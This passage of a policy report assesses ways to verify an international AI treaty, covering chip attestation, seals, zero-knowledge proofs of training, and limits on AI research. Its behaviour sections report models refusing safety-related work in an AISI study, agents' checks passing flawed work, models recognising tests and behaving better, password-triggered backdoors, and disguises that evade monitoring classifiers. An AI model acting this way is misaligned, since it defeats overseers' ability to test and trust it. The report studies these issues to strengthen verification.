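A might also submit a harmless model for testing and then use a different one. To prevent this, the machine can report a hash of the weights it tested, and the chips that later run the model can attest to the same hash. This works only if those chips are also secure. The check is also very strict, because changing a single weight changes the hash, and developers often adjust a model between testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a signed history of every change, which would let a verifier judge whether the released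 model was still close to the tested one. They estimate that the history would take one to three years to build, and the secure test one to four.

As long as chip security is weak, the machine's location matters. A could try to open a machine in its own territory and read the test, and B could try to steal the weights from a machine in its territory. A jointly guarded room would protect both the test and the weights. The states could also use the arrangement designed for re-running, in which three rival computers release an answer only when all three agree. If neither option is available, inspectors could watch the developers run the test, but they would see more than the score.

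This method works best with fixed lists of questions. Thorough testers may want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings, and the two states could not easily approve in advance a program covering everything the testers might try. Secure hardware also does not help determine whether a test measures the right thing.

### Chips that can only run finished models

Inspectors would hardly need to watch a chip that could run models but not train them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such inference-only chips would take one to four years. The lower end of that range is hard to believe, because elsewhere in the same report they say development and testing alone would take "at least 2 years, likely more", with mass production still to follow.

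It could apply only if an existing product were already unsuitable for training, and the evidence for that is weak. Companies design inference chips to be fast at inference, and have no commercial reason to make them bad at training. One engineer has published instructions for training models on Inferentia, a chip that Amazon designed for inference. Other chips carry out operations in a fixed order and lack the operations that training requires. Even with those chips, Scher and Thiergart think a skilled adversary could probably approximate the missing operations or send them to different chips.

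Recent products are far from what a treaty would need. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists 50 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) per chip for inference and 35 for training, a ratio of only 1.4. To make forbidden training take a hundred times as long, the ratio would have to be at least 100. The same article describes a rack of inference chips, the Groq 3 LPX, that Nvidia sells to work alongside its general-purpose chips. In such a combination, the general-purpose chips would help a state get round the inference chips' limits.

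A successful design would also become less useful over time, because inference-only chips, like slow links, would do little to limit training that consists mostly of inference. Inference-only chips may be more useful in domestic regulation, because companies are less capable and more law-abiding than states.

### Why neither side may trust the other's chip

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China and the United States would have different fears about them. China might suspect that Nvidia had kept copies of the secret keys, which would let someone in the United States forge reports about American data centres. It might also suspect that the chips contained a hidden way to spy on Chinese work or shut it down. The United States would worry more that Chinese laboratories could extract keys from the chips they hold. If a Chinese chip were used instead, each country would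 have the other's fears.

Examining a finished chip is not enough to rule out sabotage. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of detecting sabotage between a chip's design and its manufacture. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defence. Baker and colleagues list one basic step, checking whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches its published design, as still unsolved.

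A guarantee processor should be easier to trust than an AI chip because it is simple enough for both sides to study. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of chips picked at random. They also consider reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure makes alterations easier to spot. The two sides could configure these chips in different but equivalent ways, so that a saboteur would not know where to place a flaw.

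The parties could instead install three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result. A single compromised processor could then neither approve forbidden work nor stop permitted work. Requiring approval from all three would make false approval even harder, but it would let any one processor halt the chip.

Someone could also hide a flaw in the software. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, argues that programmers can eliminate exploitable bugs, and cites a 2013–2017 project by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Dalrymple also requires that a FlexHEG give nobody a covert channel for surveillance. A mathematical proof that the software follows its specification would help meet this requirement, but it would not show that the factory built the processor correctly.

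### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors can protect weak hardware while engineers work on something stronger. Petrie and Aarne write that the "enclosure" could be as large as an entire data centre, with guards and cameras in place of sensors and mesh. Smaller boxes with numbered seals would then reduce the area that people have to watch. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tested, tamper-evident enclosure of this kind would take one to three years but only two to ten person-years of work, since most of the work is adapting existing seals, locks and cameras.

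Seals do not have to be perfect, because a large violation would require breaking many of them. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in separate enclosures, and the operator has opened 3,200 of the enclosures for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors check 100 enclosures at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If they recognise only half of the opened ones, the chance falls to 80%, and checking 200 brings it back to 96%. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would take a tenth as many chips, inspectors would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance.

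Petrie and Aarne also propose that each enclosure regularly send a signed message that all is well, so that inspectors could go first to any that stopped sending it. But a state that expelled the inspectors could break every seal on the same day. Only enclosures that disabled their chips, or licences that were about to expire, would slow it down.

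## Cryptographic proofs of training

Sealed enclosures and replay computers require equipment that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace some of that equipment with mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines a version for training, in which a developer proves that it trained a particular model correctly on a particular dataset without disclosing either.

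The developer first publishes hashes of the dataset and the model. After training, it generates a proof that the declared procedure, applied to that data, produces those weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, without trusting a chip maker. No inspector would need to read the code. The rivals could also do without the mutually trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues include in one of their schemes.

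*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the model, but the program that checks the proof contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, and so usually reveals it.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, sounds similar, but the verifier re-runs some of the training between saved copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. Xia and colleagues describe this as taking little compute, but it gives only statistical assurance. The verifier also needs the weights and the data, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

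### What it costs to prove one matrix multiplication

Most of the computing in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Training Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, includes multiplying a 2,048 by 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. This takes about 550 billion steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would finish in about three milliseconds.

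To prove the result directly, the developer has to express every step as equations that hold only if the chip did the step correctly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, estimates about 90 equations per step, or 5 × 10^13 for this multiplication. It assumes a chip can prove a million equations a second, so 1,024 chips would need about 14 hours.

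There is a much cheaper way to check a matrix product, known as Freivalds' algorithm. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the claimed product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), B × r is (17, 23), and A × (17, 23) is (63, 143). C × r is also (63, 143), so the product passes. If the last number in C had been 51 instead of 50, C × r would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed.

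For the Llama example, this check needs about 1,600 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, as a clock wraps around at 12. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for the prime used in the blueprint.

The check needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Because the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders, rounding could make an honestly computed product fail the check. Earlier proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, but they then prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show what the chips did.

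Whole-number systems are still slow because a proof has to cover every intermediate value as well as the final result. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training makes the proof much larger by adding gradients and the records that the training program keeps between steps. Xia and colleagues cite a system that allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes of memory to prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model. The system fits on a single chip only because it handles one layer at a time.

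Faster hardware for one part of the proof speeds up the whole proof by less than it speeds up that part. One program that Xia and colleagues reviewed made a central part of the calculation eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster.

### Measured proving times

Xia and colleagues collected published results and ran six proof systems themselves. The table combines their findings with a result from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems differ in precision and security, so the times indicate only rough scale.

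| What the system proved | Weights | Time to prove | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2,048 tokens (zkLLM) | 7 billion | About 25 minutes, scaled up from one layer | A100 |
| Reading 64 tokens and writing 512 (DeepProve) | 0.27 billion | 22 minutes | A100 |
| Writing text (Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | H100 |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens (VeriLoRA) | 7 billion | 253 seconds | A100 |
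| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | 327 seconds | A100 |
| Main operations in scoring 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | A100 |

Proofs of inference are improving quickly. The company Attestable has achieved about 53 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. This supports the view in *AViD Workshop 2026* that real-time proofs for the leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. The same page lists assurance about training as a direction for future research.

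Proofs of training are much further behind. The 7-billion-weight fine-tuning step took about 11,100 times as long to prove as to perform. If that ratio held for a 90-day training run, the same chips would need about 2,700 years to prove it. The ratio would probably be higher for full training, because the fine-tuning method in the test changes only a small add-on to the weights.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a finished model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. The overhead does not depend on how long the training took, but because the proof does not cover training, it cannot show whether the developer kept to a limit on training compute.

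### The 36-month blueprint

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a proof of concept for the largest training runs could be ready to deploy within about 36 months, and estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training, and the blueprint describes the improvement as roughly five orders of magnitude.

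Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of every operation in a training step. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between machines. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor picks parts of the run at random. The developer repeats those parts on its own chips and proves that the results are correct and match the hashes. The proof's equations describe the chips' actual rounding, so the developer does not have to convert the model to whole numbers.

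Most of the saving comes from proving a sample of the work instead of all of it. For the Llama multiplication, the proof would cover 4,605 of the 33.5 million numbers in the result, which cuts the estimated time from 14 hours to about seven seconds. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance that the sample would miss them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. But if only one in a million were wrong, the sample would miss them all more than 99% of the time.

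Under the blueprint, the developer also proves only a sample of the training steps. Even with sampling inside each multiplication, proving one full step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, the suggested plan is to prove ten steps in full, plus 10,600 smaller pieces. This would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Proving 1,000 random steps in full would cost about $14 million, so the low total depends on most checks covering less than a full step.

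A limit on training compute is easier to check than the whole procedure, because a violation has to be large. A model bigger than the declared one would not match the hashes of its weights, and the taps would count any extra steps that sent traffic between machines. A developer could also use more data than it declared. If it used α times as much, each randomly chosen input would have a 1/α chance of coming from the declared dataset. The chance of exposing the extra data with Q checks is therefore

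1 − α^(−Q)

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used ten times the data it declared. If the developer used only twice the declared amount, it takes seven checks to reach a 99% chance. Such a limited audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, according to the blueprint.

### Assumptions and open problems

The blueprint covers only dense pre-training, in which every weight helps to process every token of existing text. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier.

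The developer must also make its training exactly reproducible and keep enough data to answer later challenges. One copy of Llama's weights is 810 GB, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. At the disk prices used earlier for recording a data centre's outgoing traffic, that would cost roughly €1.4 million. The developer could use less storage by saving copies less often and replaying the steps between them.

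The best-supported part of the overhead estimate is the slowdown from making training reproducible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured it at 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the text, when training a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The largest training runs also split each layer across the chips in a machine. The reproducible settings they tested cut bandwidth for the traffic between those chips by at least 64%, and the custom software that might avoid this loss does not exist yet.

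They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5–1.5%. Xia and colleagues cite a different system, which commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later re-runs samples on secure hardware. It slowed training by 11–36%. The designs differ, but the comparison suggests an overhead below 10% will be hard to achieve.

The speed of proving and the figure of 90 equations per step are also estimates. The blueprint lists 13 open problems:

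| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A cheap random check that tolerates rounding; fewer equations per step; a proof of the backward pass used in training |
| Reproducible training | A reproducible version of attention, a core operation in language models, with under 5% overhead; exact descriptions of how each type of chip rounds |
| Independent evidence | An open-design tap for very fast links; matching network traffic to the hashed results; evidence about traffic inside each machine; telling hardware errors from cheating |
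| Wider coverage | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several sites |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the private specification |

The riskiest part is the proof of the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated one for a complete language model using AI chips' own arithmetic, and their initial target is a model with only a million weights. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They have worked through a two-layer example on paper but have not shown the whole system running.

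As with re-running, hardware errors could make cheating somewhat harder to detect. The blueprint estimates that a training run the size of Llama's would suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault.

Work on these problems has begun on a small scale. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes an approved grant for one of the blueprint's researchers, who requested about $8,000 a month for up to a year. According to the application, the most likely failure is that robust protocols will be too expensive and affordable ones will be open to attack. By November, Xia and colleagues were citing the blueprint as *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, a more cautious title.

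The 36 months also end with a proof of concept, due in mid-2029. If adversarial testing then took 18 months, as in Lucid Computing's project, and installation took a year, a treaty could not rely on the system until about the end of 2031. Cankaya therefore treats re-running as the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement. Both methods sample from records the operator has already committed to, so governments could start collecting those records before choosing a method.

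### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof of one training run provides no information about other runs. A state could prove that it trained a small model within the limit while training a much larger one in secret. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols to address this by checking that a data centre's work has a property that inference naturally has and frontier training lacks. Such a check could help at a known site, but finding hidden chips would still require searches.

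At known sites, inspectors can compare the proven work with the chip-hours available, but as with re-running, they need their own estimate of how long the work should take. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, which is about 67 days of work at 40% of maximum speed. If a state declared that the run had taken 90 days, the proof would still be valid, but the chips could have done another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the extra 23 days.

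A state could also exaggerate how much work its chips had done. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses a large model's weights so that a much smaller calculation gives the same output. The provider can then produce a valid proof without running the large model, and a verifier who counted the full calculation would credit the chips with work they had not done. Inspectors could compare the claim with power readings, or watch a timed test of the model on the declared chips.

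A proof also doesn't show where the run took place, because any chips that round in the same way would produce the same numbers. A state could do the declared training at a hidden site and use its declared chips for something forbidden. To tie a run to a building, inspectors could disconnect the building's outside links, give the operator a fresh batch of data and wait for the result. They would also need to install and guard the network taps, as they would for re-running. Under a proposal outlined at the AViD workshop, inspectors would also test the chips' memory to show what it holds or that the operator has erased it.

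Another gap is that the blueprint's proof shows training began from the weights the developer committed to, but not that those weights were random. A state could secretly train a model for months, declare the result as its starting weights and then prove a short, permitted run. The two sides could close this gap by generating the starting weights from a random number they chose together, but the details of proving where the weights came from are not yet worked out. Until then, inspectors could watch the operator generate the weights and load them onto the chips.

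## Verifying model behaviour and limits on AI research

A cryptographic proof can show how a developer trained a model, but not what the model will do once people use it. States might also want to promise that their models lack certain dangerous abilities, refuse certain requests or take no part in forbidden research. Before anyone can check such promises, researchers have to learn how to measure or control the behaviour.

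In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long four methods of this kind would take:

| Method | Estimate | What researchers still had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Better evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) | 1–5 years | How to be sure that a test shows a model's full abilities and normal behaviour |
| AI systems that inspect secrets and report only a verdict | 1–4 years | How to make them competent and hard to trick |
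| Provably safe AI | 3–15 years | How to define safety mathematically and prove that a system meets the definition |
| Models that reliably refuse to help break agreements | "1–100? years" | How to make very capable models keep to a set of rules |

Scher and Thiergart grade all four "medium", but the longer estimates are hard to reconcile with a grade meant for about a year of innovation. More money and staff can speed up manufacturing a sensor but can't make the timing of a scientific discovery predictable.

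### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluations can expose a violation more easily than they can confirm compliance. If a model gives correct instructions for making a dangerous virus, testers know that it has that ability. If the model fails, they learn much less, because a better prompt or more training might have brought the ability out, or the developer might have trained the model to underperform. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a way to prove that testers have seen a model's full abilities would take one to five years, and warn that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

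Unlike a count of chips, a model's behaviour may change if the model recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

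The effect on a test can be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share p of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of tests. Testers will then measure a violation rate of

p × (1 − r)

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, inspectors will measure a rate of 1%. Asking more questions would make the estimate more precise without removing this error. Inspectors could correct for it if they knew what share of tests the model recognises, but a model that hides its behaviour might also hide what it has recognised.

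Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. The paper cites other evidence that some models do. For example, the share of tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

Researchers have found signals inside some models that correspond to recognising a test, and have changed the models' behaviour by altering those signals. Testers could use this technique to make a model act as if nobody were testing it, but they would need access to its weights and would have to agree on what the signals meant. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

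Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run tests close to those a treaty might need. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four leading models the role of coding assistant at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no such attempts, but two of the models often refused safety-related work, which left less behaviour to judge. AISI calls this kind of testing "a significantly harder scientific problem". The developer, Anthropic, also helped by letting AISI test a model before release, whereas a rival state would have reasons to mislead its testers.

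None of this evidence is a reason to shorten the estimate of one to five years. Testers have better methods than in 2024, but models have become better at recognising tests, so the upper end of the estimate now looks more realistic than the lower.

Access helps inspectors less with verifying a model's behaviour than with counting chips. An inspector in the room can confirm that the developer tested the right model and reported the score honestly. With more access, the inspector could test the model more thoroughly by retraining it or examining its internals. But no amount of access would show that a model lacked an ability if nobody knew how to test for it. Even a reliable score might not be enough because, as Baker and colleagues point out, someone still has to show that a model scoring below the agreed limit is safe.

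Governments could also judge a rival's models by their effects, such as unusual economic growth or new weapons. Scher and Thiergart estimate that methods for inferring the abilities of openly deployed models would take one to three years to build. They warn that two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to see from outside.

### AI systems as inspectors

An AI inspector would read a state's code or test its model, report whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory wiped. Baker and colleagues compare this with fixed tests and human auditors. Fixed tests reveal little secret information, but their designers have to foresee every way a state might cheat. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember the secrets they see. An AI inspector could in principle follow up on its findings without retaining those secrets, though Baker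 and colleagues could not say when one would be capable and reliable enough.

Methods for verifying routine work may be ready soon. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that programmers increasingly use AI tools to review code for bugs and security flaws, and that developers could adapt some of these tools to look for treaty violations.

Judging research is harder. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published papers and made a copy of each with one deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder plan 77.9% of the time. Even a perfect judge might not have scored 100%, because human reviewers estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid. But the models tested tended to prefer flawed plans that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and a cheat could exploit that tendency.

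Models do worse when they have to judge how valuable a piece of research would be. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had already rated, asking them to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5, which was fairly good at finding planted flaws, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

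The estimate of one to four years therefore looks reasonable, perhaps even cautious, for checking code against a precise list of rules, but optimistic for deciding whether an unfamiliar research project is dangerous.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a narrower kind of inspector, a classifier that reads everything going into and out of a model and reports only whether the content is permitted. They estimate it would take one to two years to build and add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. Proving that the operator uses it on all requests would take one to four years.

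Even a weak classifier could be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many requests. If the classifier recognised only 1% of forbidden requests and a project made 500, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 99%. This assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected, but a disguise that works for one request will probably work for the others. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest hiding the classifier's workings from the operator to make such a disguise harder to find.

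Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not trained a secret weakness into the inspector. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two states build it together. They also consider whether the inspector might have goals its designers did not intend and sabotage the verification.

### Machine-checked proofs and provably safe AI

Provably safe AI is a family of research programmes that aim to prove mathematically that an AI agent, together with the systems overseeing it, will stay within a written safety specification. If this worked, a state could publish the proof and its rivals could check it by computer.

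AI can now do much of the work of writing long proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They also wrote 87,245 lines of code for three verified checkers, which test the answers from programs that solve logic problems.

Some of the agents' work was wrong even though it had passed their own checks. One checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict. A test compared no files because the file names were wrong, which an agent later noticed and reported. The researchers concluded that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. A treaty would need the same rule. The prover's AI could write the proof, but both sides would have to trust the program that checked it.

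These results should shorten the part of the 3–15 years that goes into writing proofs, but they do little to speed up writing the specification. An exact rule can determine whether the answer to a logic problem is right, but there is no equally exact rule for whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon. A valid proof based on a poor specification would give false confidence. The lower end of the estimate is therefore most plausible for agents with narrow, precisely defined jobs, such as controlling a valve. For a general-purpose model, even 15 years may be too short.

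### Models that refuse to break agreements

States might need less monitoring if their AI systems refused to help violate treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that would carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The government's own agents could then enforce its promise to comply. The proposal depends on solving several technical, legal and political problems, including how an agent should interpret an ambiguous treaty.

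Scher and Thiergart's range of "1–100? years" covers two very different problems. They think a large research effort could make 2024's models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) within a few years. For much more capable models, they think the task could be as hard as making an AI system pursue its designers' goals. A model would also have to accept genuine treaty amendments and reject forged ones.

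AI is speeding up some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced these behaviours while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The agents could measure their progress because public tests for these failures already existed. The result supports the short end of the range for developers who want their models to behave well, to the extent that the tests can be trusted.

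A state that wants to cheat could go beyond prompting and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Most research on preventing this considers attackers who use less than 1% of the original training's computing power, or under $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state might spend more than the original training cost.

The state could also train the model to ignore its rules whenever a prompt contained a secret password. Testers would have almost no chance of guessing it. A password of ten random letters and digits has about 3.7 × 10^15 possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than a century. Inspectors would do better to re-run samples of the training, search the training data for signs of the password, and confirm that the state was using the resulting model. These checks require extensive access, and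 inspectors could still miss a well-hidden password.

The 2026 evidence therefore does not shorten the estimate for a treaty between rivals. Imperfect refusals could still be useful. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems used for engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and might report it themselves.

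### Which research leaves traces

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so some proposed agreements would also ban research that makes leading models more capable. Scher considers how governments could verify such a ban but does not settle exactly which research it should cover.

The stages of AI research differ greatly in how easy they are to detect:

| Stage | What it takes | Where evidence might appear |
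|---|---|---|
| Thinking of a method | A few experts, or a capable AI model | Notes, messages, requests to the model |
| Writing the code | The same | Code and work records |
| Small experiments | Often fewer than eight H100s | Logs of the chips used |
| Large-scale trials | Far more chips | Large jobs on monitored chips |

Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of these methods with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days. They draw about 10 kilowatts, about a thousandth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

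These experiments could also go undetected in declared data centres. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 0.1% would equal the work of 100 chips, enough to run 12 eight-chip experiments at once.

Large-scale trials are easier to detect than small ones, and researchers often need them. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important methods bring their full benefit only at large scale. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a lack of chips would slow research.

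The number of people with relevant skills is also limited, at least for now. Scher estimates it in the tens of thousands. If the research were illegal, most of them would probably stop. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. But prison sentences would do little to deter researchers whose own government had ordered the work.

### Combining checks on chips, staff and code

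Scher lists 28 methods. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that do similar but legal work, five for checking declared chips, and three for stopping capable models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher ranks the methods within each group by priority but does not estimate how many years they would take.

Some verification methods need little preparation, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Companies could also require several employees from different departments to sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way. These statements would be cheap to collect, but ineffective against a highly competent state.

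Other methods need substantial development, especially those that check what chips are doing. One option is to restrict chips to running approved models. Scher compares this with the software locks that companies put on films and music, which have a poor record.

The methods work best in combination. Suppose a company has a licence to run existing models but secretly wants to develop a better training method. It would have to register its research plans, and software would record what its staff did on their computers. An AI reviewer would read its code, and a classifier would look for requests for a model to do forbidden research. Even if the company tested the method in secret, it would probably need a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors there would check the training code for methods that were not already known.

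This last check is especially useful against a state with a small secret data centre. The state could develop a method there unnoticed, but using it on its large, monitored clusters would risk discovery. The check fails if the secret sites also have enough chips for the final training run.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI systems that can do research would make them harder to detect. At present a secret project needs both chips and experts, and any of the experts might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 529 people credited with contributing to Llama 3. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, exposure would be almost certain. If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew about the project, the chance of exposure would fall to about 10%.

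Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A state that already had a model capable of AI research when the agreement began might need only a modest hidden cluster to continue that research. Scher therefore suggests preventing such models from being developed or spreading. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. But a model may recognise these tests or deliberately fail them.

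### What inspectors can do about research

Inspectors could start working in declared organisations before the software was ready. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar full-time auditors at AI companies. They could read research plans, talk to staff and compare records with the work the chips had done.

The auditors' main difficulty would be deciding whether the research they found broke the limits. A missing chip is a clear discrepancy, but a new way of making models cheaper to run could also make them cheaper to train. Scher notes that where a piece of research will lead is inherently difficult to predict. The auditors would need the same rare expertise as inspectors who read code, and would have to make many more judgements.

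Inspectors would need the right to search offices, computers and perhaps homes to look for undeclared research. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Inspectors looking for AI research would also have less to find than those looking for a chemical weapons plant, with its tanks and pipes, because a research idea can fit on a page or in someone's memory.

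Scher warns that governments could also use such monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. One safeguard would be to require a warrant from an international judge accepted by the host country. Automated reviews could also keep most code and messages private by passing only suspicious material to a person, but this would again depend on an AI inspector's judgement.

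## Agreements that begin with inspectors and add tools later

Governments that wanted to limit AI before most of these tools were ready would have to start with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) shows how that might work. The paper's draft treaty, written at MIRI, would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI says this halt could last for decades, so even tools that took five years to build would be available for most of it.

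The United States and China would lead the coalition. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit; training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

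### Gathering the chips

Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also chose this threshold because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, even on optimistic assumptions about their speed.

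Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. This would make inspection much easier by reducing the number of sites. A million H100s in clusters of 100 would occupy 10,000 sites, but only 100 sites if each held 10,000 chips. Those 100 sites would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power, so some chips might have to stay in storage until builders added capacity.

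States would then update their registers at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction, so a state could not report working chips as scrap.

An appendix to the draft gives a different timetable, which starts with the largest clusters:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for monitoring | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
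|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 731 days |

The two timetables conflict. A state that took a year to find a cluster of 50 chips would meet the appendix's deadline but miss the treaty's. The longer deadline is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find.

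The appendix's deadlines roughly match the time that the smallest cluster in each group would need for a forbidden run, so larger clusters could finish sooner. One with 9,000 H100s would need about 1.3 days per run and would have until day 10, long enough for seven runs. The harm would be limited, because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. But a model trained with newer algorithms could be more capable than those.

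### What inspectors would do first

Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites and would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

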